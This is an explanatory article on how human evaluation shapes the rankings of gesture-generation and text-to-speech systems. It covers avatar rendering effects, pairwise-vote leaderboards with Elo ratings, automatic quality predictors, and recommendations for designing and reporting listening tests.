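A gesture system produces numbers, usually the angle of every joint in every frame. The system in *From Audio to Photoreal Embodiment* (Ng, Romero and colleagues, 2024) produces 104 joint angles 30 times a second. Before raters can judge the movement, software has to apply the angles to a character and render a video. Raters may then blame the movement for a flaw in the character, or miss a flaw in the movement because the character hides it.

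Researchers show gestures on very different characters. Most of the 26 papers that Nagy and colleagues surveyed used a character that no other paper used. At least four showed stick figures, and at least five showed bare meshes, which have the shape of a body but no skin, hair or clothes. Ng and colleagues showed near-photographic copies of real people. The GENEA Challenges remove this variation within a single test by showing every system on one character, but the choice of that character could still affect the scores, the gaps between systems or their order.

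### What a stick figure hides

Hodgins, O'Brien and Tumblin (1998), in *Perception of Human Motion with Different Geometric Models*, saw good arguments for both simple and detailed figures. A simple figure might let viewers concentrate on the movement, while a detailed one might hide it, as when a jacket sleeve covers a small change in the arm. But people have far more practice at watching human bodies than stick figures, and a body has more features to follow.

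They showed students pairs of four-second clips of a computer-animated runner and asked whether the two movements were the same or different. Each student judged 20 pairs drawn as a stick figure and 20 drawn as a solid body. In some pairs the researchers had changed the movement. One group of students saw an exaggerated twist of the torso, another saw a larger arm swing, and a third saw a random wobble in the waist, shoulders and neck. Each group had 24 to 26 people. The measure of sensitivity was

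$$\log\alpha = \frac{1}{2}\left[\ln\frac{H}{1-H} - \ln\frac{F}{1-F}\right],$$

where $H$ is the share of different pairs that a student correctly called different, and $F$ is the share of identical pairs that the student wrongly called different. Guessing gives 0.

Sensitivity was significantly higher with the solid body in all three groups, by 0.43 for the twist, 0.41 for the arm swing and 0.74 for the wobble. For a viewer who gets 73% of the answers right with a stick figure, a gain of 0.41 would raise that to about 80%, and a gain of 0.74 to about 85%.

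Hodgins and colleagues note that a stick figure might show some other kind of change more clearly than a detailed body does. When they took the tests themselves, they answered nearly every question correctly with both figures, probably because they knew the clips so well. Developers who have watched their own system for months may likewise see faults in a stick figure that raters would miss.

### Bare meshes and near-photographic people

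Ng and colleagues tested whether rendering changes how people judge generated gestures. They recorded four people with many cameras and built an avatar of each. Raters on Amazon Mechanical Turk watched pairs of videos with sound, chose the movement that looked more plausible for the conversation, and said whether their preference was slight or strong. One video always came from Ng and colleagues' system. The other showed either the person's recorded movement or the output of LDA, a rival system they had retrained on their data.

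In *From Audio to Photoreal Embodiment* (2024), some raters saw the movement on a bare mesh and others saw it on near-photographic avatars. According to the supplemental material, 600 people took part, 150 for each combination of opponent and rendering.

About 70% of raters preferred the new system to LDA with both renderings, so the ranking of the two systems did not change, though more of those preferences were strong with the near-photographic avatars. The rendering had a much larger effect on the comparison with real movement. On the mesh, the new system was competitive with recordings of real people, but on the near-photographic avatars 43% of raters strongly preferred the recordings. Developers who had tested only on a mesh could have reported that their system came close to real people.

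The better rendering also showed more of the face. A bare mesh hardly shows where someone is looking or whether they are smirking. Ng and colleagues' system generated facial movement as well as gestures, so some raters may have preferred the real recordings because of the faces.

### Four ways of showing the face

In *Reality Check*, Du, Xu and colleagues (2026) separated the face from the body in three experiments with participants from Prolific. They took one 20-second clip from each of three actors in BEAT2, the motion-capture dataset that Nagy and colleagues also used. They generated synthetic movement for the same speech with HoloGest, Semantic Gesticulator and GestureLSM. Every character followed the same joint rotations, so only its appearance varied.

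The first experiment used one detailed character with four versions of its face. One version was still, another blinked and moved its lips with the speech, a third was blurred, and the fourth was hidden behind an opaque mask like the one in the GENEA tests. Each of the 131 participants saw only one version. They watched real and synthetic movement for all three clips and rated, from 1 to 7, how well the gestures matched the speech, how human the character seemed, how likeable it was and how distracting its face was.

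Participants rated identical gestures as a better match for the speech when the character's face moved than when it was still. They found the character less human with a still face than with a blurred or masked one. The mask was more distracting than the still or blurred face. Du and colleagues therefore recommend blurring, which hides the face without adding anything conspicuous.

The face did not significantly change the gap between real and synthetic movement on any of the four ratings. Nagy and colleagues put a white mask on the character in their joint test because BEAT2 has no eye movements and its lip movements are inaccurate. The mask may have distracted their raters, but it covered every system's character, and nothing in this experiment suggests that it changed their ranking. Showing a moving face is riskier when one system generates facial movement and another does not, because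 raters may rate the first system's gestures higher.

### Seven avatars

In the second experiment, 180 people each saw one of seven avatars, all with blurred faces. The most realistic was a Gaussian avatar, which software reconstructs from recordings of a real person and draws as a cloud of small, soft blobs of colour. Two were ready-made characters of the kind developers use in applications, one detailed and one simple. The other four were a textured mesh, a bare mesh, the mannequin from an earlier GENEA Challenge and a stick figure.

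Participants saw the actor's own movement, the same actor's movement from another moment in the recordings, and synthetic movement. They rated the motion's realism, match to the speech, appeal and eeriness, and how much the gestures helped them understand.

The table shows how far apart the ratings were, in standard deviations (Cohen's d), on the avatars with the largest and smallest gaps.

| Comparison | Gaussian avatar | Stick figure |
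|---|---|---|
| Motion realism, real against synthetic | 2.65 | 0.88 |
| Match to speech, real against synthetic | 2.45 | 1.17 |
| Match to speech, right against wrong real movement | 2.33 | 1.31 |
| Understanding, real against synthetic | 1.81 | 0.75 |

The number of raters needed to detect a gap is roughly proportional to $1/d^2$. If smaller gaps shrank in the same proportion as the one in the first row, a test with a stick figure would need about nine times as many raters to detect them.

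Realism ratings differed significantly between all three kinds of movement only on the Gaussian avatar. On five of the other characters, the actor's own movement was rated more realistic than the other two kinds, which did not differ significantly from each other. On the stick figure, the only significant difference was between the actor's own movement and the synthetic movement.

Participants heard the speech while rating realism, and it seems to have affected their ratings even though they were told to ignore it. They rated real recordings of the actor's movement from another moment as less realistic than real recordings of the movement that belonged to the speech. Some of the Gaussian avatar's advantage could therefore come from making the poor fit with the speech easier to notice.

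For the third experiment, Du and colleagues removed the sound and showed 164 people pairs of videos, one with real movement and one with synthetic movement, on the Gaussian avatar, the textured mesh or the stick figure. Participants chose the more natural video and said how strongly they preferred it. The preference for real movement was 1.09 standard deviations stronger on the Gaussian avatar than on the stick figure, and 0.77 stronger on the textured mesh than on the stick figure. The Gaussian avatar and the textured mesh did not differ significantly.

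The evidence against stick figures is therefore stronger than the evidence for near-photographic avatars. Nagy and colleagues used a textured mesh of the same type in their joint test and added hair and more detailed clothing. Four of their six systems scored close together on motion realism. A Gaussian avatar might have separated them, but the silent test is only weak evidence that it would. The experiments also included only one Gaussian avatar, a man, so some results may be specific to him.

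The best avatar for finding faults may be a poor choice for a product. With synthetic movement, participants found the Gaussian avatar harder to understand than the simple ready-made character, the mannequin or the bare mesh. Synthetic movement also made the Gaussian avatar eerier than real movement did, but it did not have this effect on the simple character or the stick figure. A company that plans to use a cartoon-like character could reasonably ignore faults its users will never see.

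### Do two systems ever change places?

Changing the avatar, like changing the baselines, can shift every system's rating by the same amount or widen the gaps between systems, but neither effect changes their ranking. Apart from chance, a worse system can rank above a better one only if the avatar helps or harms one system in particular.

Appearance alone can shift ratings. Du and colleagues' participants found the simple ready-made character more appealing than the detailed one, whatever the movement. *Effect of Appearance and Animation Realism on the Perception of Emotionally Expressive Virtual Humans* (Amadou, Haque and Yumak, 2023) describes a 2021 experiment in which viewers liked a robot character better than a human one, even when both moved in the most realistic way.

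The way people watch a character can also shift the ratings. In *Gesture Evaluation in Virtual Reality*, Werner, Beskow and Deichler (2025) had 30 people rate motion capture and three systems from the 2023 GENEA Challenge, once on a flat screen and once in a virtual-reality (VR) headset. Participants rated realism, match to the speech and match to the conversation partner from 1 to 5. The table shows the averages over the three ratings.

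| Source of the movement | Flat screen | VR | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motion capture | 3.48 | 3.61 | +0.13 |
| SG | 3.46 | 3.62 | +0.16 |
| SF | 2.93 | 3.06 | +0.13 |
| SJ | 2.58 | 2.69 | +0.11 |

The overall rise was significant but almost the same for every source, and the three systems kept their order. Motion capture and SG swapped ranks, but they were never more than 0.02 apart, and the difference was far from significant in either setting.

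In Du's and Ng's experiments, the gap between real and synthetic movement was larger on more realistic avatars. No published study seems to show a change of avatar reversing the ranking of two generation systems, but these experiments were unlikely to detect a reversal. Du and colleagues pooled their three generators and say that comparing them separately would need a larger study. Ng and colleagues compared only one pair of systems, and one led by about 70 to 30. The three systems Werner and colleagues tested were also well separated.

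A reversal is still plausible between systems that have similar scores but different faults. Suppose that system A makes restless finger movements and system B has a stiff torso. On a figure without fingers, A might lead by 0.2 points. If the finger movements lowered A's score by 0.3 points on an avatar with detailed hands, B would lead by 0.1. Someone could test this on the four systems that were nearly level in the joint test, because Nagy and colleagues have released the generated movement and their rendering script.

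### Framing and choice of clips

Even with the character fixed, the organisers of a test decide which part of the movement raters see. Nagy and colleagues cropped the video at about the knees. Synthetic characters' feet often slide or sink into the floor, and raters notice these faults so easily that they might pay less attention to the gestures. The reasons raters gave for their choices support this concern. They ticked "unrealistic motion", which covered glitches and limbs passing through the body, most often for AMUSE and DiffuseStyleGesture, the two systems with the lowest realism.

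Hiding the feet can help some systems more than others, so it could change their ranking. HoloGest has a component that reduces foot sliding, but raters could not see most of its benefit. AMUSE's developers had kept its lower body still, which a full-length view would probably have made obvious. The cropped view suits a test of gestures, but a game developer whose characters are shown full-length might need a different ranking.

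The camera stayed in one place, roughly where a listener would stand, and the background was a plain room. The camera angle may matter too. Some of Werner and colleagues' participants said they could see arms passing through the body more easily from the front than from the side, but the researchers did not test this separately.

Nagy and colleagues chose clips of 7 to 12 seconds after watching recordings of all the speakers. Shorter clips often contained no gestures, and longer ones were hard to follow closely throughout or varied too much in quality to rate easily. Du and colleagues chose 20 seconds, partly to give viewers more context, since they had only three source clips. Neither team tested whether clip length changes the order of systems.

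Nagy and colleagues also removed clips where the motion capture flickered or the body passed through itself. Such faults lower the score of real movement, which makes systems look closer to people than they are. They kept clips with small finger faults, because removing those would also have removed meaningful poses such as interlaced hands.

This filter applied only to the recordings. It raises the human reference but leaves the faults in the systems' output, so the measured gap between people and machines depends partly on how strict the filter is. The ranking of the systems should depend much less on the filter's strictness, because they all generated movement for the same speech.

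## Do public leaderboards built on pairwise votes avoid these problems?

Leaderboards built on pairwise votes avoid some of these problems. People compare two anonymous clips at a time and vote for the better one, and the organisers turn the votes into one rating per system. Voters don't have to use a five-point scale, and organisers can add a new system without repeating the whole test. But the ratings still depend on who votes, which texts the systems read, which other systems they are compared with and which versions their developers enter.

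### How votes become ratings

Most of these leaderboards use the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. They report the results as Elo ratings, a scale that comes from chess. Each system gets a single number $R$, and the predicted chance that system A beats system B is

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}.$$

Two systems with equal ratings each win half the time. A lead of 200 points means a 76% win rate, and a lead of 400 points means 91%. Only the gap matters, so adding 100 points to every rating would not change the win rates.

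Nagy and colleagues ranked motion realism this way in their joint test of gesture systems. In their first results, ConvoFusion led the systems with 1102 points and RAG-Gesture was second with 1088. The gap of 14 points gives

$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{-14/400}} \approx 0.52,$$

so raters would prefer the leader to the runner-up 52 times in 100, which is almost a coin toss. To confirm so small a lead by comparing the two directly, researchers would need about 5,000 votes.

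Software finds the ratings by maximum likelihood. If $W_{AB}$ is the number of times A beat B, it chooses the ratings that maximise

$$\sum_{A \neq B} W_{AB} \log P(A \text{ beats } B).$$

At the best fit, every system's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. The leaderboards fit all votes at once, so the order of the votes does not affect the ratings, as it does when chess organisations follow the traditional method of updating ratings after each game.

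### What pairwise ratings solve

Pairwise votes are much less prone to range-equalizing bias, because listeners have no 1-to-5 scale to spread their ratings across. A listener who prefers one voice to another can vote for that voice regardless of which other systems are in the test.

Ratings can also link systems that nobody has compared directly. Suppose that A beats B in 60 of 100 votes and B beats C in 60 of 100. Each win rate corresponds to a rating gap of about 70 points, so A should be about 141 points ahead of C and beat it 69% of the time. But the uncertainties of the two gaps combine, and the 95% interval for that 69% runs from 56% to 80%. A long chain of comparisons therefore needs many votes for each comparison.

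Linking matters for a growing leaderboard because voters will rarely compare most pairs of systems directly. In *Towards a GENEA Leaderboard*, Nagy and colleagues also report early experiments on the 2023 GENEA votes, in which Bradley–Terry ratings separated the top systems more clearly and needed fewer votes to reach significant rankings.

### What a single number leaves out

The formula gives each system a single strength that doesn't change with its opponent. This is only an approximation because speech and gestures have several qualities, and where the approximation is poor, the choice of baselines can again affect the rankings.

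Suppose that A and B tie when listeners hear them together, but A beats a third system, C, 70% of the time and B beats C only 50% of the time, perhaps because A avoids C's faults. If all three pairs get the same number of votes, the best fit puts A 47 points ahead of B and predicts that A will beat B 57% of the time. Adding C to the leaderboard has created a lead that does not appear when listeners compare A and B directly. The lead grows as the organisers draw pairs that include C more often.

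Organisers also have to decide how much each vote counts. Nagy and colleagues counted a clear preference as two wins and a slight preference as one in both their realism and alignment tests. If raters find A slightly better in 55 comparisons and B clearly better in the other 45, A wins 55% of the votes under a simple count. Under the weighted count, B wins by 90 to 55. Both rules are defensible, since the simple count measures how often people prefer a system and the weighted count also reflects how strongly they prefer it. But weighting brings back a small rating scale, and what raters call "clearly better" may depend on the other clips they have seen.

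### The GENEA Leaderboard

The joint gesture test started a permanent leaderboard, which Nagy and colleagues had proposed in 2024. The GENEA Challenges compared systems built in six to eight weeks for a single event, and few of those systems came from the leading graphics and vision conferences. The leaderboard instead accepts new entries continuously, and their developers can publish the work wherever they like.

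Developers submit movement for the test recordings and a technical description of the system, and the organisers run and pay for the human evaluation. GENEA's *About the Leaderboard* promises free results in two to four weeks while academic funding lasts. If too many systems arrive, the organisers may not be able to test them all. In their proposal, Nagy and colleagues planned to turn away systems that would clearly finish in the bottom half, unless they had unusual features such as real-time generation. This saves money, but readers then can't easily tell whether a missing system was weak, untested or never submitted.

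Realism and speech–gesture alignment have separate rankings, and only realism uses Elo ratings. One overall rating would have hidden ConvoFusion's chance-level score for alignment.

When Seamless, the system that nearly matched motion capture, was added to the realism ranking, Nagy and colleagues collected 4,000 more votes, including new ones on the earlier systems. This brought the total for both kinds of test to 20,000.

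| Source of the movement | First rating | Rating with Seamless included | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motion capture | 1133 | 1118 | −15 |
| Seamless | – | 1112 | – |
| ConvoFusion | 1102 | 1084 | −18 |
| RAG-Gesture | 1088 | 1066 | −22 |
| HoloGest | 1084 | 1064 | −20 |
| Semantic Gesticulator | 1070 | 1056 | −14 |
| AMUSE | 824 | 818 | −6 |
| DiffuseStyleGesture | 701 | 684 | −17 |

Every earlier rating fell, although none of the systems had become worse. The ratings average 1000 in both versions, and Seamless entered 112 points above that, so the other seven had to fall by an average of 16 points. Apart from this shift, no rating moved by more than about 10 points, and the earlier systems kept their order.

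Although their order survived, parts of it are uncertain. RAG-Gesture leads HoloGest by two points, and the 95% interval of each rating extends about 14 points either way. ConvoFusion's interval runs from 1071 to 1097 and RAG-Gesture's from 1052 to 1080, so ConvoFusion's lead at the top of the original group is also uncertain. The voting software stopped comparing pairs early when the difference was obvious and used the remaining votes on closer pairs. DiffuseStyleGesture's interval is therefore 82 points wide, but the system is so far behind that its place is not in doubt.

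The leaderboard's ratings also describe only movement for BEAT2 recordings, as judged by native English speakers in six countries on one type of character. Yoon (2026), in *[CFP] GENEA Challenge @ ECCV 2026*, announced a new Challenge on the Seamless Interaction recordings, whose entries would join a second leaderboard. Besides realism and alignment, it offered optional tests of whether a gesture suits a particular spoken word and whether the movement suits the conversation partner. A system's BEAT2 rating cannot simply be carried over to the new leaderboard.

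### How the speech arenas work

Public leaderboards for speech, often called arenas, collect votes on websites. TTS Arena runs on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. A visitor types a sentence or takes a random one, hears two systems read it, and picks the one that sounds more human. According to TTS Arena's *Voting*, visitors cannot skip or declare a tie, and they see the systems' names only after voting.

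Voters need a Hugging Face account at least 30 days old, whereas an earlier version of the leaderboard, TTS Arena 2.0, let people vote without logging in. Only votes on random sentences that the voter hasn't changed affect the ratings, which stops someone from repeatedly choosing a sentence that suits one system. The operators also exclude votes that look automated or coordinated.

The ratings come from a Bradley–Terry fit to all counted votes and centre on 1500. According to TTS Arena's *Ranking*, a system needs 100 votes to appear and stays marked as preliminary until it has 300. The fit pulls ratings slightly towards the average, because a system that won all of its few votes would otherwise get an infinite rating.

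The leaderboard sorts systems by the lower end of their confidence interval instead of the rating itself. For example, a system rated 1560 ± 40 would rank below one rated 1540 ± 10, because the lower ends are 1520 and 1530. This keeps new systems from ranking high after a few lucky wins, but it also means that a system can climb without improving, by collecting more votes.

The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis relies mostly on paid listeners, who for English are native speakers living in the USA or the UK. Its *Text to Speech Benchmarking Methodology* describes several rules that address problems in ordinary listening tests. The firm adjusts all clips to the same loudness, uses a fixed set of clips for each system, and screens votes for quality. It also limits how many of a system's comparisons can be against any one opponent, and gives less weight to pairs that recur often. Changing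 the strength of that weighting did not noticeably change the rankings, so uneven opponents probably have little effect on this leaderboard.

It also runs two arenas because listeners may prefer a voice rather than the system behind it. In the Provider Voice Arena, which is closer to what customers hear, each system uses up to eight of its company's own voices, covering men and women with American and British accents. In the Controlled Voice Arena, every system imitates the same eight recorded speakers in English, which makes it a fairer comparison of the underlying technology. Companies can ask for particular voices in the Provider Voice Arena, so part of a high rating there may come from choosing the voices well.

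### How close the top systems are

A version of Artificial Analysis' *Speech Arena Leaderboard* with systems released up to July 2026 ranks 92 of them using their companies' own voices. The firm fixes the rating of one system, Zonos-v0.1, at 1000 points. The win rates in the last column are calculated from the ratings.

| Rank | System | Rating (95% interval) | Comparisons | Expected wins for the leader |
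|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Simba 3.2 | 1229 ± 16 | 1,632 | – |
| 2 | Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS-Plus | 1227 ± 16 | 1,611 | 50.3% |
| 3 | Gemini 3.1 Flash TTS | 1212 ± 13 | 2,978 | 52% |
| 9 | Realtime TTS-2 | 1189 ± 14 | 2,190 | 56% |
| 10 | Eleven v3 | 1173 ± 12 | 3,920 | 58% |
| 92 | Polly Standard | 809 ± 16 | 3,500 | 92% |

The leader would beat the runner-up in about 503 of 1,000 comparisons. If the gap really is two points, it would take around 240,000 votes to show it by comparing the two directly. Artificial Analysis publishes a range of plausible ranks for each system, and Simba 3.2's range is 1 to 2. The difference between the top and bottom of the table is much clearer. Simba 3.2 would beat Polly Standard, an Amazon system from 2016, more than nine times out of ten.

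Small leads at the top of the Artificial Analysis leaderboard have not lasted. When it listed 71 systems, Realtime TTS 1.5 Max was first with 1208 and Gemini 3.1 Flash TTS was second with 1204. On the list of 92, Gemini has 1212 and Realtime TTS 1.5 Max has 1196. On another version of the leaderboard, Fun-Realtime-TTS was first, two points ahead of Gemini. These changes are unsurprising with intervals of 13 to 16 points, but the company in first place could still have truthfully advertised that rank each time.

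### Different voters, texts and questions

Voters answer different questions in different arenas. In TTS Arena, they choose the clip that sounds more human, as do the expert listeners in Design Arena's *Audio Realism Benchmark*. Artificial Analysis describes its ranking as based on which clip sounds more natural, but voters on its site choose the "preferred voice". These questions can have different answers. Girard and colleagues found that, of six companies' voices, Rime's seemed the most human but were not the ones people most wanted to talk to. Artificial Analysis also accepts a vote after three seconds of each clip, so a voter may miss a mispronounced number near the end.

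Artificial Analysis tests pronunciation separately. Reviewers check whether each system correctly reads difficult items such as email addresses, dates and place names, and the score is the share they judge correct. Unlike an Elo rating, this score does not depend on which other systems are tested.

Results from another arena show how large such differences can be. VoiceArena's *What 44,000 Human Votes Reveal About Where Text-to-Speech Models Actually Fail* (2026) covers nine systems in six languages. Five of the systems also appear on Artificial Analysis' list, which is for English. VoiceArena left ties out of its win rates, although they made up 39.8% of the votes, so the last column shows the rates recalculated with each tie counted as half a win.

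| System | Artificial Analysis rating | VoiceArena win rate, no ties | Win rate with ties as half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash TTS | 1212 | 86.9% | 72.8% |
| Eleven v3 | 1173 | 71.1% | 62.3% |
| Speech 2.8 HD | 1172 | 39.6% | 43.6% |
| Fish Audio S2 Pro | 1123 | 42.4% | 46.0% |
| Sonic 3 | 1071 | 40.3% | 44.1% |

Counting ties shrinks Gemini's lead over Eleven v3 from 15.8 points to 10.5 but leaves all nine systems in the same order. The choice of arena matters more. Eleven v3 and Speech 2.8 HD are one Elo point apart at Artificial Analysis, but their VoiceArena win rates differ by more than 30 percentage points. Based on the Elo ratings, Sonic 3 should lose to Speech 2.8 HD about 64% of the time, yet it has a slightly higher VoiceArena win rate than Speech 2.8 HD.

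Differences in language probably explain much of the disagreement. On VoiceArena, Microsoft's Dragon HD Omni won 48.6% of its decided comparisons in English and 12.6% in Japanese. Grok TTS won 61.9% in English and 27.5% in Japanese, where listeners flagged added words about seven times as often as in English. VoiceArena's prompts also include many booking codes and other details that are easy to misread. Its scores are plain win rates instead of Bradley–Terry ratings, so they depend directly on each system's mix of opponents and languages. Bulbul-V3, in third place, had about a fifth as many comparisons as the most tested systems.

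Even within one language, an overall rating can combine several different rankings. Rashad's *On the integrity of the Arabic TTS Arena leaderboard* describes an audit prompted by users' complaints that highly rated voices sounded worse than their rank suggested. The system Audar-TTS-V1-Pro had won 91 of 92 comparisons in one day, which looked like manipulation. A proposed filter would have moved it from second place to fifteenth.

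The auditors concluded that the votes were genuine. The system was especially good at Saudi and Gulf Arabic, and many of that day's sentences were in those dialects. Nearly two-thirds of all votes were on Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written variety, where a different system led. Other systems led for Egyptian, Levantine and Maghrebi Arabic. The arena kept all 6,622 votes and added a separate ranking for each dialect, although some of these rankings are based on few votes. More votes on the old mixture of sentences would have made the combined ranking more precise, but few users wanted a ranking for that mixture.

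### Who decides which versions enter

A leaderboard can mislead even if it counts every vote correctly, because developers may be able to test many versions and publish only the best. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh and colleagues, 2025) made this criticism of Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard for language models on which Nagy and colleagues based their own ranking method. The paper analysed about two million votes on 243 models from 42 providers and found that a few large companies, including Meta, Google, OpenAI and Amazon, could privately test undisclosed versions before a release. Meta tested 27 such versions before releasing Llama 4.

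Choosing the best of several scores raises the expected result even when the versions are equally good. With an interval of ±16 points, the random error of a rating has a standard deviation of about 8, so the best of ten equally good versions will score about 13 points too high on average. On the Artificial Analysis list, that is the gap between fifth and ninth place. Votes cast after the release would gradually correct a lucky score, but they would not remove a real advantage that a developer gained by picking the version that best suited the arena's voters and prompts.

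Arena, which operates Chatbot Arena, replied that the evidence did not support a claim in the paper and defended the platform's integrity. It confirmed that it shows the best models more often, whoever made them, to give users a better experience. It added that the largest laboratories often have several of the best models and that it also samples models from other providers. Showing a system more often does not by itself raise its Bradley–Terry rating, but it makes the rating more precise and, if the arena shares the votes, gives the developer more feedback on what voters like.

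TTS Arena has rules against selective entry. Developers can submit an unreleased system under a codename, but TTS Arena's *Submit a model* says the operators reveal its identity after a set period or number of votes, however well it has done. The operators also refuse to test several versions of the same system at once. Developers can still withdraw an entry before the reveal, so a weak version may disappear without anyone learning whose it was, and they could also try versions one after another. Artificial Analysis treats a major update as a new system with no votes carried over, and keeps listing earlier versions while they remain eligible.

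These rules apply only after a system enters. A leaderboard cannot correct for good systems that never enter, and open-weight systems may be able to enter only if the arena or a hosting company runs a copy.

### Automatic scores trained on human ratings

Votes are slow to collect, so researchers also train software to predict how listeners would judge speech. *Progress and Challenges in DNN-based Objective Quality Assessment of Synthesized Speech* (Cooper, 2025) reviews these programs. A typical one starts with a neural network that has learned general features of speech from a lot of unlabelled audio. It averages those features over a clip and converts the average into a predicted MOS. Training adjusts the network until its predictions are close to the ratings from a listening test.

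Programs that predict listeners' ratings can be accurate on speech similar to their training data. MOSNet, trained on ratings of voice-conversion systems from 2018, reached a rank correlation of about 0.9 with listeners' ranking of the systems. But accuracy drops on new languages and new kinds of synthesis, where developers most want a prediction.

The training ratings also depend on the test they came from. If an older voice scored 4.0 in a test full of poor systems, and a better voice scored 3.5 in a test full of excellent ones, a program trained on both sets of ratings would learn that the older voice is better. Cooper therefore warns that researchers cannot combine ratings from separate MOS tests into one larger dataset. For this reason, Cooper and Yamagishi had listeners rate all the BVCC systems in one test.

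One large test solves the pooling problem, but so few of the best systems differed significantly in it that the software can learn little about them. As a result, most programs in the VoiceMOS Challenge 2024 put very roughly a fifth to a third of the 253 pairs among the top 23 systems in the wrong order, judging by the programs' rank correlations with listeners. By the same estimate, the best program got about a tenth wrong.

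Some of those errors come from noise in the listeners' own ranking. The best program's result also shows that software can learn to distinguish between close systems. But a developer comparing two similar systems cannot assume that a popular predictor will rank the better one higher, even if it has a correlation of 0.9 on a test with a wide range of quality.

Training on preferences instead of scores reduces the effect of context. Researchers take two ratings that the same listener gave in the same test and keep only which was higher. The program then learns a score $f(x)$ for each clip $x$, for instance by fitting

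$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(f(x_A) - f(x_B))}}.$$

This is the Bradley–Terry formula on a different scale, except that the program computes the strength from the audio instead of fitting it to votes about that system. A strict listener or a demanding test shifts both ratings without changing which is higher. Cooper reports that this approach beat UTMOS, a widely used predictor, and was less sensitive to range-equalizing bias, so researchers could combine several datasets. Its predictions still depend on the listeners, languages and questions in the original tests.

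A single predicted score hides differences between listeners. Other programs also learn each listener's habits, so they can tell a harsh rater from a poor clip. Cooper notes that in every available dataset, listeners rate the same audio very differently, and that nobody fully understands why.

For gestures, the available automatic measures are further from replacing votes. Nagy and colleagues compared seven of these measures with the human results for their six original systems. One, which measures the distance between generated and real movement, correctly separated the two least realistic systems from the other four. Measures of how well movement fits speech did worse. RAG-Gesture came closest to motion capture on the automatic measure of timing relative to speech, but people gave it the lowest alignment score.

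Another measure checks whether a system reproduces the joint positions of meaningful gestures. It had a Kendall's tau of 0.73 with the realism ratings but −0.14 with alignment, even though its design is closer to a measure of alignment. With only six systems, none of these correlations was significant. Nagy and colleagues have released their votes partly so that others can train better predictors. Those predictors would learn from the votes of English speakers who watched one type of character move to BEAT2 recordings, so researchers would have to check them against new votes before using them for another language, character or dataset.

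## How should a test be designed and reported so that its ranking can be trusted?

Baselines, wording, listeners and sentences influence every test, but researchers can choose ones that fit the claim they are testing and publish enough detail for others to check the test. Much of the current advice for speech came out of a seminar that Edlund, Le Maguer and colleagues organised in January 2025 at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German computer-science centre. Cooper and colleagues turned its discussions into a guide for reviewers, and Bailly and colleagues wrote a position paper for that year's Speech Synthesis Workshop. For gestures, the most detailed example to follow is the protocol that Nagy and colleagues developed for their joint test on BEAT2.

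### What to decide and what to publish

Cooper and colleagues recommend designing the test around the paper's claim. If a paper claims better pronunciation of certain words, the test sentences must contain those words. If a system is for language learners, language learners should rate it. Many papers claim only that a general-purpose system sounds more natural than the last one. Good systems are now hard to tell apart with ordinary MOS tests, so Cooper and colleagues ask that these papers in particular explain why the new system did better.

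The claim being tested determines the baselines, which should include the systems that readers would otherwise choose. Cooper and colleagues want baselines to be open-source or described well enough for others to rebuild. They also warn that when systems speak with different voices, listeners' ratings may reflect a preference for one speaker.

Researchers should publish the exact question they asked listeners and the rating scale, including its steps. Papers often report "naturalness" when listeners answered a differently worded question. Cooper and colleagues ask authors to cite the procedure they followed and list any departures from it. Chiang and colleagues recommend reporting every detail, because nobody knows the true ranking of the systems, so nobody can show that one set of choices is correct.

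Readers need the number of listeners, clips per system and ratings per clip to work out how uncertain a result is. Of the 80 papers that Chiang and colleagues surveyed, 51 did not say how many people rated each clip, and 72 did not say how many clips each person rated, which readers need to judge how independent the ratings are. A paper should also say how the researchers recruited, paid and screened the listeners.

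For MOS and MUSHRA scores, Cooper and colleagues recommend tests based on the order of the ratings, such as the Wilcoxon test. They note that the Bonferroni correction can hide real differences. One remedy is to test all the factors together before comparing individual systems. Another is to choose a few important comparisons in advance and correct only for those.

Researchers should release the samples and the test itself. Le Maguer, Lecorvé and colleagues (2025), in *Enabling the replicability of speech synthesis perceptual evaluations*, explain that nobody can reproduce a listening test exactly, because the original listeners would remember the first run and new listeners would differ from them. Other teams can only repeat the procedure with new listeners, so they need the complete procedure. Le Maguer and colleagues built replikant, an open-source platform that packages the clips, screens,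 settings and anonymised answers into a "recipe" that another team can run.

The BEAT2 protocol covers similar ground for gestures, and most of its rules answer a specific problem.

| Rule in the BEAT2 protocol | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|
| The original developers prepare their own systems | Poorly retrained baselines |
| Each team submits five outputs per recording | Teams choosing only their best output |
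| Raters judge realism from silent clips | Speech influencing judgements of movement |
| Raters judge alignment on one movement with two soundtracks | Realistic movement earning credit for matching the speech |
| All systems appear on the same character | Differences in appearance |
| Raters give reasons for their votes | A score that doesn't show what went wrong |
| The organisers release the videos and votes | Later teams having to rebuild old systems |

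Nagy and colleagues concede that people watching someone talk don't fully separate realism from alignment, because whether a movement looks natural depends partly on the context. Their test separates the two because developers often try to improve one or the other.

### A narrow or a wide range of systems

There are good arguments both for and against testing systems of widely varying quality together. The argument against is that most claims concern systems of similar quality, and Cooper and Yamagishi found that listeners separate these better when the test leaves out weak systems.

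A narrow range can also save money. For an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of $d$ at the 5% threshold, each system needs about

$$N \approx \frac{15.7\,s^2}{d^2}$$

independent ratings, where $s$ is their standard deviation. Suppose that $s$ is 1 and that removing the weak systems stretches a gap from 0.2 to 0.3. Each system then needs about 175 ratings instead of 390. The saving disappears if the stretched scale also makes listeners' ratings spread out by half as much again, because $s$ and $d$ then grow together.

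A narrow test is precise, but it gives the weakest system a low score, so anyone who saw only that score would think the system was poor.

The argument for including a wide range of quality is that listeners who hear both bad and excellent speech know what the ends of the scale mean. Scores then keep more of their everyday meaning, and replacing one system should change the other systems' scores less. Zieliński's jazz-rock experiment showed that anchors stabilize the ends of the scale better than the middle, but a narrow test without anchors stabilizes neither.

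In *A Dataset for Automatic Assessment of TTS Quality in Spanish* (2025), researchers used a wide range of speech quality to reduce range-equalizing bias. They presented clips in batches of five so that listeners could compare them before rating, and used a pilot study to help choose clips of widely different quality for each batch. They also included deliberately degraded synthetic speech, and discarded the answers of anyone who rated a human voice the same as a degraded clip. A test with a narrow range of quality has no such easy check, because an attentive listener may well rate a person and a good synthesiser the same.

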